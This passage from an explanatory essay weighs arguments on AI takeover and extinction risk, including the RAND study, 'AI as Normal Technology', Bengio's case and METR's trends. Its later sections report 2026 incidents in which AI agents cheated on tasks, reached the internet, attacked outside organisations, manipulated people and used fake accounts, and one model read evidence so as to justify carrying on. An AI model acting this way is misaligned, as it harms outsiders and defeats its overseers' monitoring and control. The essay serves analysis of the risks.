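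Secrets also leak. At least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and in 2025 nine TSMC engineers took more than a thousand photographs of the company's newest manufacturing process before they were caught. Alon adds that in one 2026 survey 48% of employees admitted to putting sensitive company or customer information into AI chatbots. This is good evidence against relying on secrecy, but it doesn't refute Ball's claim that some knowledge exists only in the way a group works together, because a photograph of a diagram doesn't capture that knowledge.

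But an AI might not need to have TSMC's knowledge to benefit from it. Hayek himself argued that economies cope with scattered knowledge through the price system, which lets people use what others know by buying what they make. Apple orders its most advanced chips from TSMC without knowing how to make them. An AI with money could do the same, or hire people anonymously to do physical work, as Alon suggests. Dispersed knowledge is therefore a weak obstacle to an AI that gains power while the human economy keeps running, but a much stronger one to an AI that tries to kill everybody, since the people who have the knowledge would die too.

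The argument about experiments is more even. Alon imagines freezing the rest of the world while 10,000 copies of an AI each think ten times as fast as a person. In one day they would do 100,000 days of thinking, or about 274 years' worth. They might make many discoveries by connecting known results from different fields, as Google's founders did when they adapted the ranking of papers by citations to rank web pages by links. But nobody can run an experiment in a frozen world, so the example leaves out the bottleneck that Ball describes.

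Copies of an AI can run experiments in parallel, but how much time this saves depends on the problem. A hundred independent experiments that each take three weeks can all finish in three weeks. If each one depends on the result of the one before, they take 300 weeks, or nearly six years, however many copies there are. Ball himself wants automated laboratories that can run thousands of experiments in parallel, and has written them into public policy, because he thinks AI's predictions will be of little use until someone can test them. If these laboratories are built, the need for experiments will slow an AI down less.

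Paul Christiano, a former government safety official, doubts that an AI's lack of real-world experience would protect us. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If nothing slows development, he sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. Ball would presumably ask how such a system had learned to deal with armies and officials it had never encountered.

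The break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in summer 2026 provide some evidence about oversight. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, says that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May, about two months before they hacked other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. OpenAI made its first, partial disclosure only at the end of July.

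Human checks did not prevent the early steps that Ball thought they would make difficult, but the groups of agents did not last, and nothing that happened came close to a takeover. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as Scribner summarises it, listed the abilities in which AI would have to improve greatly before it could cause a loss of human control: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. None of these requires an AI to deduce physics from a falling apple, and agents showed early forms of several of them that summer.

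### Which premises carry the conclusion

Most of Ball's premises still hold despite these replies: intelligence is not knowledge, exact prediction is often impossible, some know-how is very hard to extract, and experiments take time. Together they are a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine thinks for an afternoon and invents a technology that nobody can resist.

These limits do not establish Ball's conclusion, because they apply to every agent. People have built empires and nuclear weapons despite knowing little, predicting badly and having to wait for experiments. To show that an AI would fail, Ball also has to show that humans would keep enough of an advantage in money, numbers and physical control to defeat an opponent that has the same limits to a lesser degree. He depends on the sixth premise for this, but mostly asserts it.

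He came closer to defending it in the interview with Wiblin, where he argued that connecting AI to physical systems takes decades of investment and construction. This is a strong argument against an overnight takeover, but a weaker one against a takeover after those decades, when the systems are in place. Ball's imagined Claude 10, which runs much of the country's infrastructure, would not need to raise capital or get past many human checks, because people would already have given it what it needed.

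All of the obstacles on his list would hinder an AI that has to seize power, but they do little to stop people from gradually handing power over because each step is convenient. Ball takes this possibility seriously. He told Wiblin that AI could reshape society in ways nobody controls without any model "going rogue", and that he found it "very troubling" that no one had described an attractive and stable society after superintelligence. A permanent loss of control would count as an existential catastrophe.

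The reader who brought up *AI 2027* also thought Ball was implicitly claiming that AI progress will stop before AI can do all the work of the economy. The argument would be better, the reader suggested, if Ball said which tasks AI will never manage. The reader gave the example of the extremely complicated machines that print the finest chips. Humans build them without being omniscient, so building them cannot require omniscience. But the reader agreed with Ball that takeover seems unlikely if AI cannot do all of this work, because it could not keep itself running afterwards.

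### The RAND extinction study

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptical of AI doom and of the value of numerical forecasts of it. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

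The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They counted only complete extinction, not the collapse of civilisation, and examined three means an AI might use.

The report judged *nuclear war* the least likely to kill everyone. It considered governments giving AI a role in nuclear decisions, AI deceiving the decision-makers, and AI taking control of weapons without authority. Even if an AI launched all the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000, Vermeer wrote that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. A great many people would die, but some would probably survive.

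*Engineered pathogens* worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread it rapidly around the world. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out.

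The team's third possibility was *deliberate heating of the planet*. Ordinary climate change would leave somewhere habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable for humans. The report called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It added that AI's role was unclear, since a human group could in principle make the gases too.

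From these cases the team derived four things that an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died.

Vermeer wrote that an AI without all four would fail. But he thought someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, because companies are already trying to make AI more autonomous and researchers have observed models that can scheme and deceive. This is one reason the study does not call extinction impossible. Another is that an AI could combine methods. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable, a pathogen might not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes on the remaining population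 centres followed. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The study gives no probability. Vermeer calls all three scenarios "immensely challenging", which could describe a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million, so the study cannot settle an argument between people who hold those figures. His advice against halting AI development rests instead on the view that people care a great deal about AI's benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He does recommend research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

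The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objected that the team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods humans already know. A reader replied that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and that critics should name one the study had missed. Both points are fair. Three people failed to find a reliable method, which is some evidence that none is easy to find, but weak evidence about what a much more capable planner could find.

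The Observatory's more important criticism is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever came next. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty for an AI, since the Netherlands also faced an invading army, and an AI would need some equivalent of the soldiers and officials who then ran the occupation. But the study doesn't address loss of control at all, so someone could accept all its findings and still think an existential catastrophe of that kind likely.

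If an AI took control, the study's claim that extinction could not happen by accident would also be weaker. RAND argues that an AI would have to intend extinction, partly because it would have to hide its preparations from people who would otherwise stop it. If people could no longer stop it, the AI would have no need to hide anything, and people might die as a side effect of some other project. A reader of Ball's essay compared this to the way humans have endangered rhinos without setting out to destroy them.

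The fourth item on RAND's list, survival without human maintainers, is close to what Ball's critic conceded about machines that could not sustain themselves. If enough people died today, power stations and data centres would soon stop, and the AI would stop with them. An AI with any foresight would therefore have reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them. How long that protection lasts depends largely on how quickly capable robots spread. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warned policymakers that millions of robots might one day be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

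## Why do others trust slow adoption and existing institutions?

Ball expects a superintelligent AI to fail if it tries to seize power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that people can keep AI from getting that much power in the first place, because societies adopt new technology slowly and can set conditions as they adopt it.

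### From invention to diffusion

The essay divides progress into four stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to companies, laws and habits. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods need not change society quickly. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before their effect appeared in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work.

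Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions were partly based on what doctors already knew.

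Safety risks also slow product development. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could safely expand their road tests only a little at each step.

### Capability, power and control

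Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from *power*, the ability to change one's environment. A model that is brilliant at choosing investments still has no power over a bank's money until someone lets it trade or it breaks in. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that enough capability will bring power, so they concentrate on giving AI the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power.

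Narayanan and Kapoor describe many ways to control AI besides alignment. Auditors can test a system before release, and monitors can call in a person when it behaves unexpectedly. Circuit breakers can halt it automatically, as stock exchanges halt trading after sudden falls. The security principle of *least privilege* limits a system's access to what its task requires. Companies have a commercial reason to use these controls, because customers will not pay for AI that makes too many errors. Having a person approve every action seldom works, because the approver either slows the system down or approves actions without checking them. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

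Their optimism depends partly on a more doubtful claim, that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who work with AI. They admit that in chess the human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they treat chess as an exception because it depends on fast calculation. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is hard to explain by speed alone. A person who cannot follow a system's reasoning may work with the system without having much control over it.

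### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

The essay treats *accidents* and *arms races*, in which competitors cut corners on safety, as familiar problems for companies and safety regulators. Makers of steamboats, cars and packaged meat all had arms races, and regulation ended many of them by making companies bear the cost of the harm they caused. Among self-driving car companies, cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission when estimating catastrophic risk, because armies have strong reasons to adopt dangerous technology quickly and in secret.

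They doubt that alignment can prevent *misuse*, because a model often lacks the context to determine how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. The main defences therefore have to be outside the model, such as spam filters against fraud and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. AI can also strengthen defences, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

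Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misalignment using a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes all the world's resources to do it. They reply that nobody would give such a system important responsibilities. A robot that robbed a shop when sent to fetch paperclips would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to act differently. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, including being able to inspect a model's internal workings.

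The essay's argument for gradual trust works well for a clumsy AI but much less well for a deceptive one, which would try to pass the early tests. The argument then depends on whether inspection improves faster than deception. The essay gives reasons to hope that it will, but no measurements.

### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit damage. It includes early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, AI incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations through licences or bans on freely downloadable models. They think this would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, and that it would create single points of failure. If thousands of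 services relied on one company's model, a single flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

They argue that drastic measures would do real harm if AI turns out to be normal. They worry most about people and companies using AI to exploit, watch or dominate others, and concentrating the technology in a few hands would make these dangers worse. They also admit that policies that spread AI widely, such as support for open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They would still pursue such policies, but cautiously and while preparing to change course.

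By May 2026 they sounded less sure that governments would take their advice. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that governments had been reluctant to invest in resilience and might have to take more burdensome and less effective emergency measures. An adviser who says the risk is low because institutions will adapt should therefore say which institutions are adapting and how quickly.

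### What a median says about a rare extreme

Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome. They give no probability of catastrophe, and argue elsewhere that such probabilities have no sound basis. If 100 equally likely futures were ranked from best to worst, the ones in the middle would look fairly ordinary whether AI caused a catastrophe in 1 of the 100 or in 30. Someone could therefore accept the essay's forecast with a p(doom) of 0.1% or 30%.

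A median is more informative when outcomes cluster around it, as people's heights do. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. This suggests two clusters of futures, one in which AI behaves like electricity and one in which it doesn't. We can't infer the size of the smaller cluster from a description of the larger one, even an accurate description.

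They do call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, but they do not mean by this that it is small. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the matter. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI of the kind people will build cannot become catastrophically misaligned, and a 10% chance that it can, in which case disaster is as likely as not. The overall risk is then

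0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%.

A risk can be speculative in the essay's sense and still be high enough to alarm most people. To get from the essay to the low-risk view, a reader must also judge how likely its assumptions are to fail.

### Mueller and the neglect of society

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who has studied information technology for four decades, is more willing to dismiss the danger. The University Network's *Georgia Tech Scholar* summarises his argument from the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He says computer scientists are often poor judges of how technology affects society. He also argues that AI systems pursue the goals people give them, and that when they go wrong the fault usually lies in those goals. In one video game, an AI steering a boat learned to circle part of the course collecting points instead of finishing the race. He says programmers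 can fix such a fault once they see it. He would leave each use of AI to the laws and agencies that already cover it, such as copyright law for training data and the Food and Drug Administration for medicine.

Mueller compares misaligned AI to companies that satisfy the letter of a regulation while defeating its purpose. The comparison is good but less reassuring than he suggests, because regulators can take years to notice and close a loophole, and some companies become powerful enough to keep it open. His remedy works if people notice the fault in time and can still change the system. People with high estimates of the risk disagree with him on both points.

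*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 results in two large scholarly databases. It found many bold claims with little support. Some authors assumed that machines would become conscious, while others calculated dates and probabilities for events that nobody can reliably model. Hardly any discussed the chips, investment, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and declining research productivity would slow any attempt by AI to improve itself.

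These findings are a reason to distrust many published arguments for high risk, but they do not show that the risk is low. Bareis and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the scenarios are "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. They acknowledge that their databases leave out some relevant work, and much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any rigorous scholarly work on the sceptical side either, so they reconstructed three of its common arguments themselves in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

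### Checkpoints for intervention

One of these arguments is that humanity will have several chances to stop before AI can destroy it. Swoboda and colleagues list five such checkpoints:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligence;
- keeping control of the resources it needs;
- deciding whether to automate the whole economy;
- denying it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- switching it off if it becomes dangerous.

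Some experts argue that people could intervene at each step towards a catastrophe, and so can prevent it. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the argument briefly when he wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, find the argument weak because they think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is created offer little protection. It could earn money on financial markets, hack its way into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off. They assume a superintelligence that greatly outperforms people in almost every field, including persuasion and strategy, an assumption that Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor would all dispute.

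Their criticism of the decision to build does not depend on it. To stop in time, people would have to recognise that a planned system was dangerous and then persuade every capable company and country not to build it. AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and competitors have reasons to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Governments can act more forcefully, but the US suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models only after their release.

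Having several checkpoints is reassuring only if failures at them are largely independent. Suppose there are five, and people have a 20% chance of missing each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that international rivalry raises the chance of missing each checkpoint to 90%. The chance of missing all five is then at least 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 6%. Anyone who relies on this argument should therefore ask what could make all the checkpoints fail together, and a race between countries is an obvious candidate.

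### How quickly is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who see rapid adoption confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this does not show how many people use it or what they use it for. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. In 2024 about 12% of American doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

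Figures from late 2026 show much wider use, though a lot of it is still shallow. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was 37%, no higher than before.

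These numbers fit the essay's economic forecast well. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and a reader can accept one without the other. National averages can also hide higher AI use where it matters most. The Census figure is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and the companies that build AI use it even more heavily.

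### Harm before adoption

Slow diffusion offers little protection against someone who wants to do harm. A criminal gang can start using a new AI system immediately, even if a hospital spends years testing it. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the essay's account of the labour market but thinks that AI's cyber and biological risks justify extraordinary government action. In its reply, *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. Its case against misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more and on how much governments spend on defence, and the history of electricity has little bearing on either.

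An AI system can also cause harm before its developer has released it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. However, in summer 2026 agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, although nobody had put them in charge of anything important. The damage was limited, and one could see the episode as the kind of early failure that leads companies to tighten their controls. But it happened during development, when the main safeguards in their essay, such as customers' caution and rules for each industry, barely apply.

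### Predictions that already look doubtful

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reasoned that human performance at these tasks is already close to the limit. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought people anywhere near the best possible forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant trained people with modern tools, not unaided human brains.

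So far, the evidence has weakened both predictions without refuting them. Language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute projects that they will match superforecasters around mid-2027, which would still not mean outperforming them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the model won most one-to-one debates against people when it had personal information about its opponent. But the people in those debates lost nothing by changing their minds, and the prediction was about people acting against their own interests.

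A third prediction concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build its successor. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it. They did not consider it decisive, because slow institutions and the need for real-world experiments would still constrain a better-designed model. But they admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve it.

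Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good result from one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

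The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps researchers design, train and debug new models. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he did not claim that the process runs without people. He linked this help to a faster release schedule, with four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without its best model improving faster. What he described roughly matches the essay's prediction that the automation of AI research would increase gradually.

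The October report is not decisive either. DeepMind's internal index of its models' capabilities was still rising at a steady rate in October, which might mean that AI adds little to research, or that it adds a lot while the remaining problems get harder. If the index began to climb much faster without a matching increase in computing power or staff, Narayanan and Kapoor would, by their own account, have reason to doubt their thesis.

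## What is the case that the risk is substantial?

People who hold the concerned view do not need to show that an AI catastrophe is certain, or even that it is more likely than not. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems may soon exceed people at most strategic work, including research, planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Developers cannot yet reliably give AI systems the goals they intend.
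3. Competition between companies and between countries shortens testing, so someone may build such systems before solving that problem.
4. People might not be able to recover from a failure.

If all four premises hold, humanity could permanently lose control of its future or die out. The argument does not require much confidence in any one premise. Someone who gives each a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put the chance that all four hold at 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

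### The reasons behind each premise

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by some 30 countries. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that AI could be dangerous without matching every human ability. Matching the best people at AI research would be enough, because a developer could then run hundreds of thousands of copies to build better systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, most of whom thought that automating AI research carried serious risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

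Bengio explains the second premise with an example. A developer gives an AI a main goal, G, and a safety rule, S, written in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong if the AI can easily achieve G under every reading of S. Otherwise, it will tend to find a reading that permits G, as a company's lawyers find ways to raise profits within the letter of the law. Mueller also compares AI to companies that seek loopholes, but expects people to correct the faults they find. Bengio doubts that people would get many attempts against a system better at law than they are. Engineers also design how an AI learns rather than what it does, so it is hard for them to see what it has learned.

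Bengio thinks companies and countries are racing, each with its own reasons to discount a risk that would fall on everybody. With perfect cooperation, he points out, alignment would be unnecessary because everyone could agree not to build dangerous systems.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defends the fourth premise on the grounds that officials need days or weeks to understand a threat and agree on a response, while a superintelligence might do irreversible damage in hours. Bengio adds that bargains between opponents last only while neither can be confident of defeating the other. Ball accepts much of the first premise but rejects the fourth, doubting that even a superintelligence could take over.

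### Bengio's replies to sceptics

Bengio puts the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about. Because so much is at stake, he wants very strong evidence of safety, and he finds that most sceptics offer intuitions instead. Requiring such evidence is a reasonable rule for deciding what to do, but it does not make a catastrophe more probable, so an adviser who puts the risk at 0.5% could accept the rule without changing that estimate.

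Bengio tells those who think human-level AI is decades away that laws and treaties can take decades too. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including Bengio, expected its abilities to take decades to arrive, so uncertainty about the date is a reason to start early. He tells those who want to speed up development for its benefits that a somewhat later cure for cancer is worth accepting if that lowers the chance that everyone dies.

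Some critics compare concern about AI to *Pascal's wager*, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should determine what people do. Bengio replies that the losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable, and that the probabilities are not tiny. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. This reply works against anyone who accepts a figure near 5%, but it is much weaker against someone who has examined the premises and arrived at one in a million.

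### What they want governments to do

Bengio concludes that governments should regulate AI and pay for far more safety research. He favours laws that set broad principles and leave regulators room to adapt, and company boards that include independent scientists and members of civil society. He also wants international treaties, which could rely on advanced chips that run only code approved by an authority both sides trust. He admits that this scheme could fail if training AI became much cheaper.

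*AI 2027*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, has two endings. In one, developers keep racing and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading American company slows down, switches to systems whose reasoning people can follow, and keeps control. The group did not offer the second ending as a plan, but the contrast shows that it thinks the outcome depends heavily on whether developers slow down in time.

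Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, according to Scribner. In January 2026 he criticised "doomerism" for its exaggerated language, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, but judged the world considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. According to Semafor, he proposed safety research, transparency rules and limits on chip exports to China at the time, with democracies moving fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies. By June he was more worried about how slowly governments act. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking walking tree.

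In September he went further, calling for slower development of the most advanced models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His company describes the aim as a coordinated approach that others can verify. He asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In a sequel on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

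The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is less than a tenth of the delay itself, presumably because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. If the estimate is about right, one company can do little alone to postpone these capabilities, which supports both the third premise and Amodei's case for coordination.

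### How far today's systems fall short

The panel that Bengio chairs does not think the danger exists yet. In its 2026 report, it named five AI abilities, including long-term planning and resisting shutdown, that would first have to improve greatly.

People with a low estimate of the risk can point out that this list is long and that society has time to respond as AI acquires each ability. Those who are more concerned will notice that customers want two of the items, long-term planning and access to real systems, so companies are working hard to provide them. The evidence is clearest for planning.

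METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that skilled people have also attempted and records how long the people took. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, the longest time horizon would reach about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

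The AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the trend's doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would barely change the trend because it would affect old and new models alike.

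On the low-risk reading, these tasks are a poor guide to danger. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out that METR's chart covers programming and AI research and does not measure the likelihood of a takeover. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and warned that it might not extend to other work. Strategy against human opponents is work that computers cannot check in this way.

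METR's results on judgement support this reading. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the newest models' designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

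Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to reading the chart literally, but if horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of only about 18 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's practical horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. This matters more, because a gap that keeps widening could mean a much longer delay.

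### The incidents of 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that in six of 141,006 test runs, its models had reached the real internet and attacked outside organisations. It later found a seventh run, from January, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The seven runs made up four incidents, each during a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The usual safeguards on released models were off, as is standard in such tests.

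Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers reran the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository. They restarted the run from several points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its behaviour, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, recognised a real system much more often. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had pursued its task recklessly.

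Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but continued in most reruns.

People who hold the concerned view see in these incidents the disregard for limits that they would expect from the second premise. None of the models needed a hostile aim to do harm. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and Mythos 5's written reasoning would have led one of the company's newer automated monitors to judge that nothing real was at stake.

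*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) gives the milder reading that a faulty test was the cause, not a model deciding to break out. Every run involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no attempted concealment, coordination or goals beyond the task, and the damage was limited. In the January case, the model tried eight times to give up, but another fault in the test prevented it, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). Anthropic also found that safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

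A separate case is harder to blame on a misconfigured test, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer, which is deception, though of an outsider. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* noted that AISI found no resulting harm and no escape from the test environment.

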